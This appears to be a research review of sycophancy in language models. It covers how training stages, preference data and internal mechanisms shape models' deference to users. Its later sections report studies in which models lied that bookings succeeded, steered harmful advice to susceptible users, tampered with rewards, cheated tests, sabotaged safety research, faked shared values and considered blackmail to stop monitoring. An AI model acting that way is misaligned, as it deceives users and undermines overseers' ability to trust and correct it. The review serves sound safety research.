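Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate a model's confidence from its susceptibility to influence. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages (a base model and the models trained from it) on multiple-choice questions. For each question they read off the probability of every option, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". They then calculated

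gap = ln(probability of the model's own answer / probability of the suggested answer),

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it.

The model adopts the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose a base model gives the correct answer a probability of 75% and a wrong one 25%, so its gap is ln 3, or 1.1. A suggestion with a push of 1.5 makes the gap negative, and the wrong answer becomes more likely, at 60% to 40%. Suppose a chatbot trained from this model starts at 99% to 1%, a gap of 4.6. The same push lowers its probability of giving the correct answer only to 96%, and a push of 3.0 lowers it to 83%. Even with the push of 3.0, the chatbot looks less sycophantic than its base model by the usual measure, the *flip rate*, although the user's opinion influenced it twice as much.

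In practice, training after the base stage made the models' typical lead over the runner-up answer two to twenty times as large, while their accuracy on most of the tests rose by only a few points. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, found the same with 56 open models. On identical questions, the base versions gave up correct answers 23.3% of the time and the instruction-tuned versions 16.3%. Nearly all the improvement came from greater confidence. Relative to that confidence, the tuned models were not detectably harder to sway. Tuning did not reliably protect models below about 7 billion parameters, and it made some of them much worse.

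Gupta, Zhang and colleagues report the opposite pattern in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026). They added misleading cues to questions, including suggested answers, irrelevant facts and wrongly solved examples. Llama 3.1's base model followed the cues 11 times, and its instruction-tuned version about 5,950 times. OLMo 2 changed 5.3% of its known answers before supervised fine-tuning and 57.7% afterwards. Four of their five model families also appear in Yao and colleagues' study, so differences in prompts and cues probably explain the disagreement. Flip rates for base models seem too sensitive to the set-up to show on their own at which stage sycophancy appears.

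The two studies agree more closely on what happens inside the models. Gupta and colleagues looked for traces of each cue in the base models' internal activity and found a clear one only for an explicit suggestion. This is consistent with a base model representing the user's suggestion internally even when its answer doesn't change.

### Deference and capitulation

Yao and colleagues conclude that sycophancy covers two behaviours with different origins. They found *deference*, which means shifting an answer towards a claim in the prompt, in every base model. All of them moved further towards a professor's answer than towards that of a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". They compared ten pairs of such sentences in each lineage on four sets of questions. In 196 of 200 comparisons, the same sentence was more persuasive for both the base model and its released descendant.

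Much of this deference may just be models repeating whichever option the prompt mentions. The neutral sentence "One of the listed options is B" moved models between half as far and fully as far as a professor's endorsement did. In base models, an endorsement from the professor or the user added only about one unit to this effect. By the final release, that addition had grown to between two and four units in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but stayed about the same in models built on Llama 3.1. So pretraining produced deference, and later training made it several times stronger in some models.

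The researchers measured capitulation by letting the model answer and then objecting, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers, and they almost never backed down on the fifth of questions where they were most confident. Every further-trained checkpoint backed down more often than its base at every level of confidence. The released models backed down more than half the time on the answers they were least confident in. But the researchers could measure only three base models, because OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

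Capitulation did not come from any single stage of training after pretraining. Tülu 3 capitulated most after supervised fine-tuning and less after preference training, whereas OLMo 2 capitulated more after every stage.

The models changed their answers even more often when the user named a wrong option. "I think the answer is B" changed 12 to 52% of the trained models' correct answers when it came before the question, and 61 to 100% when it came in reply to the model's answer. OLMo 2 gave up all of its most confident answers. The researchers call this compliance, because a reasoner weighing evidence would keep confident answers more often than uncertain ones. Qwen2.5's released version did so, keeping about three-quarters of its most confident answers. However, Llama 3.1's base model also gave up about half its answers when the user named an alternative, regardless of its confidence, so the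 contrast between base models and chatbots is clearest when the user objects without offering an alternative.

This distinction explains some of the conflict in earlier research, because different teams measured different behaviours. It does not explain why Perez and colleagues disagreed with nostalgebraist, since both measured agreement with an opinion in the prompt.

### Yielding on different questions

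In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) examined many more stages, testing 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, including 504 pretraining checkpoints. They used short moral accounts, such as one by a person who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. The user then either applied pressure, by disagreeing or questioning the verdict, or made a neutral remark. They measured capitulation by subtracting the chance of a changed verdict after the neutral remark from the chance after pressure.

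In most lineages, both deference and capitulation appeared before post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect of a contrary opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps, when developers introduced text containing instructions late in pretraining. K2-Horizon 3.7B capitulated from its earliest available checkpoint. Apertus 8B hardly capitulated until supervised fine-tuning, which raised the effect from 10 points to 27. Between the base model and the final release, the effect typically changed by 11 points, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

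The two teams asked models to defend different kinds of answers, which may explain why finding so much capitulation in base models seems to contradict Yao and colleagues. Huang and Cai's models had not chosen the verdicts they were defending, and a model may abandon an answer more easily if it didn't give that answer itself. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 abandoned such verdicts 46% of the time even after a neutral remark.

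Post-training had a clearer effect on *which* questions a model yielded on. On the peanut account, a contrary opinion raised Hermes 3's chance of changing its verdict from 12% to 94%, but raised that of Meta's own chatbot, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, only from 49% to 60%. In models that had supervised fine-tuning, that stage typically set part of the final pattern, and preference training set most of it. For Tülu 3 8B, using the preference-trained checkpoint's responses to pressure to predict where the final model would yield removed 85% of the remaining error. Using the responses of a different chatbot built on the same base removed only 19%.

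Similar scores before and after preference training therefore don't show that the training had no effect on sycophancy. It may have made a model less sycophantic on some questions and more sycophantic on others, and these changes could cancel out in the average.

### Sycophancy from neutral-looking data

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a large effect of preference training in the same OLMo 3 model that Yang and colleagues tested. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, they challenged checkpoints on 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study could answer. The fine-tuned checkpoint gave up 12% of its correct answers, and the checkpoint after DPO gave up 32%.

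The training data contained almost nothing that looked sycophantic. In about half of the answer pairs, OLMo's developers simply labelled an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than one from a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B. A language model classified about 6% of both the preferred and the rejected answers as agreeing with the user. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time. The model trained on these pairs still became more sycophantic, even though the data lacked the reward for agreement that Shapira and colleagues describe.

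Blank and colleagues trace the effect to the two models that wrote the answers. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one in their tests. DPO trains a student model to favour text that the preferred writer is more likely to produce than the rejected writer, so the student can pick up general differences between the writers, including tendencies that no single answer displays. Training only on pairs from these two models produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the smaller model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%.

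The researchers repeated the training with 15 pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Larger models also tended to be more sycophantic, so it's hard to tell whether the students learned sycophancy specifically or learned to resemble larger models in general. Many training pairs each contributed a little to the effect. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not help, and 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to reproduce it.

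Yang and colleagues found that the same stage added only 3.3 points to OLMo 3's SycEval score. Their rebuttals named a wrong answer and sometimes supplied fabricated support, and the fine-tuned model already gave in to 60.5% of them. Blank and colleagues mostly used challenges that offered no alternative, which left more room for an increase. Both groups found that Tülu 3 became slightly less sycophantic after its official DPO stage. But when Blank and colleagues retrained it on pairs written by the two Qwen models, its sycophancy rate more than doubled. The effect of preference training on sycophancy therefore depends heavily on the source of the answers.

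### Where human approval comes in

These experiments test a training method more than they test human preferences. Nearly all of OLMo 3's preference labels came from a rule about model size or from GPT-4.1's judgments, and Tülu 3's came from a GPT judge. These models could therefore become sycophantic during DPO without any human rater having preferred flattery. Even if they don't, human raters might still have caused sycophancy in other models.

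Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how much the answers in three public datasets of human judgments validated the user. In the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had analysed, people preferred the more validating answer 35.5% of the time and the less validating one 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which gathers judgments from people in five countries.

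Many of the largest gaps came where the user was right and validation was appropriate, but even this approval could teach a model to associate agreement with reward. When users made indefensible moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters still favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less validating one. Human approval does contain a signal that could teach sycophancy, but its strength depends on who is rating and what developers ask them to judge. The team did not train models on these datasets to test whether they would become sycophantic.

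Researchers trained a small Llama model against automated judges whose marking schemes either emphasised a value such as supportiveness or favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the schemes that emphasised the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained with the opposite schemes. The researchers had selected 20 values likely to produce this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values gave mixed results. A developer can therefore introduce a little sycophancy by carelessly defining a value such as supportiveness, even without using human raters.

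Some sycophancy appears only when a chatbot is in use. Placing a paragraph about the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A paragraph about someone else had little effect. No training took place between these tests, so a model's score at the end of training doesn't determine how sycophantic it will be with a particular user.

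### Approval inherited through examples

Human approval may influence supervised fine-tuning even though it comes before preference training. Chatbots that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning text for these open models, so a new model that imitates their answers could inherit habits that human raters rewarded. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, because the companies behind the older chatbots do not publish how they trained them.

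There is some evidence that models can acquire sycophancy by imitation. When Blank and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 on the preferred answers alone, its sycophancy rose, though by less than half as much as with DPO. Most of those answers came from models that had already been through post-training, and they contained almost no open sycophancy. OLMo 3 had already had supervised fine-tuning before this experiment, so the result doesn't show how much sycophancy a base model would acquire in its first round.

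Base models may pick up sycophancy from chatbots used to prepare their pretraining data. Of the five base models Gupta and colleagues tested, only Qwen2.5 often followed misleading cues. It did so about 5,580 times, compared with 3,680 for its instruction-tuned version. Its developers had used earlier Qwen chatbots to filter its pretraining text and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed but could not test the idea. The jump in OLMo 3 when instruction text was added to its pretraining could have a similar cause.

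Inheritance from earlier chatbots is unlikely to explain all sycophancy. Perez and colleagues found it in base models in 2022, before text from ChatGPT could have spread across the web. A more controlled test would fine-tune two copies of one base model on answers to the same requests, one set written by people and the other by a preference-trained chatbot. If only the second copy became sycophantic, fine-tuning would have passed on the effects of the chatbot's preference training.

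### What the timing says about goals

If a model is sycophantic before reinforcement learning rewards it for pleasing people, the simplest explanation, that this reward created a desire to please, cannot account for how the sycophancy began. But training could still attach a goal to the existing habit. Sycophancy that appears early could also involve a goal, since persona directions form near the start of pretraining and a model could learn to play characters who want approval.

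A late increase in sycophancy also does not show that a goal has formed. OLMo 3 became more sycophantic during DPO even though no examples rewarded giving in to users. Picking up some of a larger model's general tendencies would explain this, whether the larger model gave in out of habit or because it had learned to seek approval.

Comparing whose claims change a model's answers is slightly more informative. If sycophancy were an effort to please the user, the user's opinion should sway a model more than a third party's. In De Marez and colleagues' tests, a very confident user changed 47% of correct answers, a random person's testimony changed 46%, and an expert's changed 55%. That looks more like deference to any confident claim than an effort to please the user. However, Yao and colleagues found that the user's insistence swayed models more than a professor's did, so the evidence is mixed.

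If sycophancy came from a single drive to please, its different kinds should also tend to strengthen or weaken together. In Tülu 3, preference training raised agreement with users' opinions from 84.8% to 92.0% but reduced how often the model gave in to factual rebuttals from 50.9% to 45.1%. Separate habits explain this more easily, although a model with a single drive to please might have learned that users value firmness about facts. The factual tests cannot distinguish these explanations because they record only whether the model changes its answer, not whether it tries to please the user in some other way.

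## Whether a sycophantic model knows the claim is false

A chatbot that endorses a false claim may not know the answer. It may have some idea of the answer but reasonably treat the user's word as further evidence. Or it may have the information that the claim is false and endorse it anyway. More knowledge would fix the first case, and the second may not need fixing. The third is more troubling because something must be outweighing what the model knows. People who suspect that a model has learned a goal usually have this case in mind.

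Asking a model for the answer in a separate conversation, as Sharma and colleagues did with their poems, rules out only the possibility that the model lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. To learn more, researchers have tested whether changes in models' answers are consistent with probability theory, and have examined the models' internal workings.

### How far a user's opinion should move a model

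Suppose a model thinks there is a 20% chance that a museum opens on Mondays, and a user says they believe it does. Suppose also that users say this 60% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives

P(open, given the user's opinion) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43%.

A rise from 20% to 43% is therefore justified, although the model should still think the museum is probably closed. A rise to 80% would be too large. If the model had started at 1%, the same opinion would justify a rise to only about 3%, so honest updating is a poor explanation when a chatbot drops an answer it held very firmly.

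Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate the justified part of a shift in a model's probability from the rest. They gave models some evidence about an outcome and asked for a probability. They then added the opinion of a named third person who expected the outcome, and then replaced that person's name with "I". If a model responds only to the information in an opinion, its probability should move about as far for a stranger as for the user, so they count any extra movement for the user as sycophancy. The tasks were predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country.

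All six models in the comparison shifted further for the user than for the third person. The table applies the average shifts for five of them to a model that starts at 50%.

| Model | After a third person's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |

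Most of GPT-4o mini's shift occurred regardless of whose opinion it was given, and only about a fifth was specific to the user. The two small Llama models shifted very little when the opinion came from the third person but a lot when it came from the user.

The third person is an imperfect control. A user may know more about the matter than a stranger with a randomly chosen name, and a model may already be giving the stranger's opinion too much weight. Atwell and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to calculate what each model should have concluded from its own stated estimates, but that calculation covers only the evidence, not the opinion. By that standard, the user's opinion generally increased the error where a model had already overreacted to the evidence and reduced it where the model had underreacted. Calculating the justified response to the opinion itself would also require the model's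 estimates of how often users would say such a thing if it were true and if it were false, as in the museum example.

A user's claimed expertise provides another check, because an honest reasoner should give more weight to a professor than to a beginner. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small open models multiple-choice exam questions, along with a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. The models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average. When the user also claimed to be a beginner or an expert, no model's rate changed by more than 4.4 points. Changing "they believe" to "I believe" had a larger effect, increasing agreement by 13.6% on average.

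This is hard to reconcile with careful weighing of evidence, although Yao and colleagues' models did rely more on a professor than on a stranger who was nearly always wrong. The 63.7% also includes questions that the models could not have answered unaided, which probably explains some of the agreement.

### Reading a network and interfering with it

Each layer of a network represents the text as a list of thousands of numbers, called the network's activity at that layer. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of those numbers that researchers train to tell two kinds of text apart, such as true and false statements. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random false statement as more likely to be false than a random true one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Steering* means adding a direction to the activity, as in the persona-vector experiments.

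Researchers use *circuit analysis* to find the model components responsible for a behaviour. Most such work on sycophancy focuses on *attention heads*, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Researchers switch heads off, or replace their output with the output the same heads gave for a different prompt, and see how the answer changes.

Probes can separate true statements from false ones even in models that haven't been trained as assistants. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tested probes on 20 of these base models, using pairs of statements that differed only in the answer, such as whether a man served in the United States Army or the Marine Corps. Their more elaborate probe scored 0.82 on the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and 0.94 on the largest. They wrote new test data because the wording alone reveals the label in many public datasets,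 so a probe can score well on them without detecting any knowledge in the model.

### A shared circuit for sycophancy and lying

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues that sycophantic models register the user's error. Pandey studied twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from Google, Alibaba, Meta, Mistral and Microsoft. In one set of prompts, a user states a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" In another, the model judges whether an isolated statement is true. For each set, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their output differed between the true and false versions, then compared the top-ranked heads from the two sets.

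In Google's Gemma 2 2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same, compared with about one expected by chance. The overlap across the twelve models ranged from 40 to 87%, with a median of 67%. Pandey also told seven of the models to lie, and 25 to 74% of the top heads for that task were top heads for sycophancy. "Lying" in the paper's subtitle, *The Shared Sycophancy-Lying Circuit*, refers to a signal that distinguishes true from false assertions, and Pandey does not claim that the models intend to deceive.

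Switching off the 13 shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its agreement with wrong answers from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy at judging isolated statements hardly changed (69% to 70%). Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge. The experiment is good evidence that Gemma uses these heads to disagree with mistaken users, but weaker evidence that it detects the mistake when it agrees anyway. With the heads on, Gemma disagreed 72% of the time, and the rankings averaged over all the prompts, so the signal may have come mainly from conversations in which it corrected the user.

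The results for Qwen3-8B support Pandey's claim better in one respect, because information about falsehood was readable from the model's activity even though it agreed with the user's wrong answer every time in the test. A probe trained to distinguish the model's activity when users were right from its activity when they were wrong could also tell true statements from false ones in isolation, with a score of 0.85.

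Other results for the same model weaken Pandey's argument. Switching off its shared heads reduced agreement by 61 points, the opposite of what happened in Gemma, so the heads do not play the same role in every model. The model's accuracy on isolated statements was 50% both before and after, the score expected from guessing on a balanced test, so this result cannot show that its knowledge survived. A model that said yes to everything would produce both the 50% accuracy and the constant agreement. If that is what happened here, the model's agreement has little to do with pleasing users.

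The effect also becomes harder to locate in large models. Neutralising the shared heads in Llama 3.1 70B made no clear difference, but removing the sycophancy direction from the model's activity raised agreement by 10.5 points. Pandey suggests that other heads compensate for the neutralised ones.

Pandey also compared how strongly a model leaned towards the right response at each layer in conversations where it resisted and in those where it gave in. In Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, the difference was largest partway through the network and then shrank. Pandey interprets this as the model detecting the error and later overriding it. But a large difference midway could also mean that the models gave in when they had detected the error less clearly. In Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was largest at the final layer, with no sign of a later override.

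### Whether the right answer ever forms

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the components that carry the user's opinion. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using only questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they took the model's activity without the opinion and substituted it, one layer at a time, into the run with the opinion. The layers where this restored the original answer showed where the opinion had taken effect.

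In Llama 3.1 8B, the user's opinion began to influence the last position of the prompt at around layer 12, but the model's answer was settled only after layer 16. A small group of early attention heads carried the opinion, and probes on these heads could read the user's answer but not the correct answer well. Switching off a few of these heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the other two models, the signal was spread over more heads.

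Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of giving its letter, so the heads were not simply copying words.

Switching off these heads makes a model agree less, whereas switching off Pandey's heads made Gemma agree more. The two results are compatible. Chen and colleagues point out that Pandey found heads by contrasting right opinions with wrong ones, so those heads probably reflect truth rather than the user's view. Losing information about whether a claim is false should make a model less able to object, while losing information about the user's view leaves it with less to defer to.

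Researchers disagree more seriously about whether a sycophantic model ever arrives at the right answer internally. Wang and colleagues measured which option Llama 3.1 8B favoured at each layer. The model developed a strong preference for the correct answer in the later layers when the user gave no opinion, but not when the user suggested a wrong answer. The paper's title describes the truth as overridden, but this looks more like a failure to retrieve it. Chen and colleagues' results offer an explanation, since an opinion that comes before retrieval can steer it towards the wrong option.

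Wang and colleagues also replaced Llama's activity with its activity on prompts that contained no opinion, which reduced its sycophancy by 36%. But they did this at the last layer, where the answer is almost complete, so the result explains little about how the model reached that answer.

The form of the question may account for part of the conflict with Pandey. To answer "Am I correct?", a model has to judge only one claim, and it could register that something is wrong with the claim without retrieving the right answer. A multiple-choice question requires the model to find an answer, and the user's suggestion can interfere with that.

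Chen and colleagues found a different mechanism when the user asked "Are you sure?" without offering an alternative. Only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as before. Several of the heads that mattered only in this situation strongly encoded the correct answer, and substituting their earlier output helped to restore it. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress the correct answer. This supports Yao and colleagues' distinction between deference and capitulation, and of all these experiments it comes closest to showing a model changing its answer while still representing the original as true.

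The correct answer was always the one the model had just given, so the heads may encode the model's previous answer rather than the correct one. Repeating the experiment on questions the model first answered incorrectly would distinguish between these possibilities.

### Agreement and praise inside the network

If a single drive to please caused all sycophancy, its different forms might share an internal signal. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise. They ran models on scripted exchanges in which, for example, a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the assistant agrees, sometimes calling the user brilliant. They kept only questions the model could clearly answer, which meant that the right answer was at least 2.7 times as probable as the next best and that the model gave it in at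 least 80% of 50 attempts.

In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, agreement with true claims and agreement with false claims looked almost identical, with a similarity of 0.99 (0 would mean unrelated). By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to 0.07. Praise was nearly unrelated to both in every layer.

Steering the model towards agreement with false claims changed how often it agreed with them by an average of 16.6 points, and changed the other behaviours by only about one point. The steered model rarely contradicted users who were right, as it would have if steering had merely made it say false things. The effect was much smaller on harder questions about popular misconceptions. The model agreed with misinformation 49.8% of the time without steering, 52.7% when steered in one direction, and 45.3% when steered in the other.

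Vennemeyer and colleagues wrote the assistant's replies themselves, so the contrast between true and false agreement mainly shows that a model processes the two differently when it reads them. It may not distinguish them in the same way when it generates the agreement itself.

In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied replies in which models either held their position or gave in after a user pushed back on a fact or a matter of opinion. In Gemma 3 12B, the directions for giving in on facts and on opinions were similar (0.84), and probes trained on one kind recognised the other well, scoring 0.87 and 0.91. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions were nearly unrelated (−0.11), and the probes scored only 0.61 and 0.70 on the other kind. The two forms of sycophancy therefore share a representation in some models but not in others.

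Pandey found almost unrelated directions for facts and opinions in every model tested, including a smaller and older Gemma. The results may differ because the teams recorded the models' activity at different times. Pandey recorded it before the model replied, when it would mostly reflect the claim under discussion, while Baez and colleagues recorded it after the model had decided whether to give in.

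Two behaviors can have a common motive even if their directions are unrelated. A job applicant who wants to impress an interviewer may laugh at her jokes and praise the company, using different skills for the same aim. A shared direction wouldn't establish a common motive either, since two habits can rely on the same mechanism.

### From knowing to wanting

A probe can extract information from a network even if the network does not use it. When Pandey trained Mistral 7B against sycophancy, the model's agreement with wrong answers fell from 28% to 2%, but the probe's score hardly changed, from 0.844 to 0.836. The signal was about as easy to detect after training as before, so finding it in a chatbot does not explain why the chatbot agrees with a wrong answer.

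Interventions provide better evidence, because they show whether changing the signal changes the answer. But even evidence that a model knows a claim is false would not show that it has a motive for making the claim. In the Stroop test, a psychologist shows someone the word "red" printed in blue and asks for the colour of the ink. People sometimes say "red" although they can see that the ink is blue. They say it without wanting to, because reading is so practised that it interferes with naming the colour.

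The heads that Chen and colleagues found could work in a similar way. They carry the user's answer to the place where the model is about to retrieve its own, which skews the retrieval. This doesn't require the model to prefer one outcome to another. So even if further work confirms that models register users' errors, it would strengthen only the premise of Yudkowsky and Soares's "knows better" argument, and only for short factual questions. It would not make the inference from that premise to a rival goal any more certain.

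"I believe" has a larger effect than "they believe", perhaps because the model seeks the user's approval or because it habitually goes along with whoever is speaking. To separate these explanations, researchers could vary what would please the user while keeping the stated opinion the same. Suppose a user says they hate being agreed with, then later suggests a wrong answer. A model that seeks approval should become more willing to correct this user. If the opinion only skews the model's retrieval, the model should still tend to give the wrong answer. Recording the opinion heads at the same time would show whether their influence depended on the user's preferences or only on the stated opinion.

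## Whether sycophancy spreads to other behaviour as a goal would

Short factual questions can show that a user's opinion sways a model, but they reveal little about what else the model would do to please someone. Several teams have therefore trained models to misbehave in one setting and tested them in others. A model with the goal of winning approval should find new ways to win it in those other settings, while a model with only a narrow habit of agreeing should not.

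A model with the goal of winning approval would have a reason to flatter users, hide bad news or exaggerate its success, but no reason to praise Nazis to someone planning a dinner party. If narrow training made a model worse in ways that please nobody, a change in its general character would explain that better than a goal of winning approval.

### From flattery to tampering

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) tests whether models that learn sycophancy go on to *reward tampering*, which is altering the process that computes their own reward. Tampering would be a striking sign of a goal, since a mere habit of agreeing with people would not lead a model to interfere with its own scoring. But *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) points out that Denison and colleagues found tampering only in very rare cases,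 after training models on a carefully designed series of tasks.

The series of tasks makes the result harder to interpret. If each task resembled the next, the models may have generalised only between similar tasks, and never directly from flattery to tampering. The low rate of tampering is also evidence against a settled desire for reward, because a model with that desire should have tampered whenever it saw the chance, though it may seldom have seen one. And if Turner is right that models don't necessarily come to want their reward, a model could care about pleasing people without caring about its reward.

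### Learning from users' ratings

Williams and colleagues' own experiments were closer to what a company might do with a thumbs-up button. The researchers started with Meta's Llama 3 8B, which had already been through safety training, and had other language models play its users and rate its replies from 1 to 10. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both groups, and repeated the process with the updated model.

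The simulated users wanted emotional support, advice about a risky action, political discussion or help with a booking. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging them to do harmful things. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction asked for reassurance about taking medicine from work to sell, and the model called her plan clever and told her she was only borrowing. In the booking conversations, the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model lower when it admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

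The researchers tried to prevent this by having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model then stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of them, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o mini often failed to recognise this subtler tactic as harmful, so training went on rewarding it, which may be why the model appeared to find a new method.

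The models' behaviour in settings they had not trained on is more informative. One model trained only on advice about risky actions, where it learned to leave out the dangers, but it also lied consistently about bookings. The two tactics involve quite different statements, but both keep the user happy for the moment. A goal of pleasing users would produce this transfer, but so would a general habit of giving people good news. Transfer also occurred between only some of the settings.

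The same training often had no effect on two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests, even when every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. A model that would help a user justify theft was hardly more willing than before to accept a wrong answer to a quiz question. A general desire for approval should have made it more willing to do both.

### Targeting the users who reward it

Few real people would reward a chatbot for feeding their addiction, so Williams and colleagues also mixed two kinds of user in the emotional-support conversations. Susceptible users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, while the others preferred sound advice. The model could read notes that described the susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and to behave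 properly with everyone else.

Some invented ratings show why training would lead to this.

| The model's behaviour | Rating from susceptible users (2%) | Rating from other users (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 5 | 7 | 6.96 |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 9 | 7 | 7.04 |

Encouraging every user would sharply lower the average rating. Encouraging only the susceptible users barely raises the average, but it adds four points to the rating of every conversation with one of them, and training can use that difference to reinforce the behaviour.

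A model that flatters people who reward flattery and disagrees with people who reward disagreement is stronger evidence of a goal than one that flatters everyone, which may have only one fixed way of responding. The selective model behaves as an approval-seeker would, because it wins approval by different methods with different people. It also shows some skill at recognising which kind of person it is talking to.

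In one version of the experiment, both kinds of user began with identical messages and no notes distinguished them, so the model had to tell them apart from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. With the invented ratings above, a model unsure about a user would gain from harmful encouragement only if the user was more than about 56% likely to be susceptible. The researchers likewise expected the model's error rates to depend on how common susceptible users were, but they did not vary that proportion.

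Another version of the experiment makes the targeting look less like a goal. The researchers removed the remarks about gullibility and made susceptible users fond of red and the others fond of blue. The model learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target gullible ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made it more careful at first. A rule such as "encourage people who like red" would explain this behaviour even if the model had no interest in approval. Researchers could test this by adding a user who likes red but says he wants to hear hard truths. A model seeking approval should give him sound advice, while a model following the rule should encourage him anyway.

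The models' written reasoning doesn't resolve this either. Williams and colleagues told one model to write down its motives before replying and to keep asking itself why it had them. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Once it wrote that it needed to validate a man's beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy", which sounds like a goal. But the model had never written such reasoning during training, and it was told to give a deep motive whether or not it had one. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, because the model found a justification for whatever training had rewarded.

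### When narrow training changes a model broadly

The effects of other kinds of training have spread much further, and in directions that a desire for approval cannot explain. In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to broad misconduct. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning models to write insecure code. The models went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. Marks and colleagues cite this experiment in support of the persona theory. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time after this training, and 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

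Later in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that *reward hacking*, earning reward through a loophole instead of doing the task, could have a similar effect. They used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks with exploitable checks. The models learned to cheat, and also pretended to share their developers' values, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Preference training removed the misconduct from ordinary chat, but Dubiński and colleagues report that up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models carried out tasks on their own. If cheating can have such effects, the apparent-success-seeking that Greenblatt describes might spread beyond overselling work.

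Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the spread in Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints on passing the tests by cheating. They averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague to expand its own role. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in the runs where it never learned to.

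### The effect of permission

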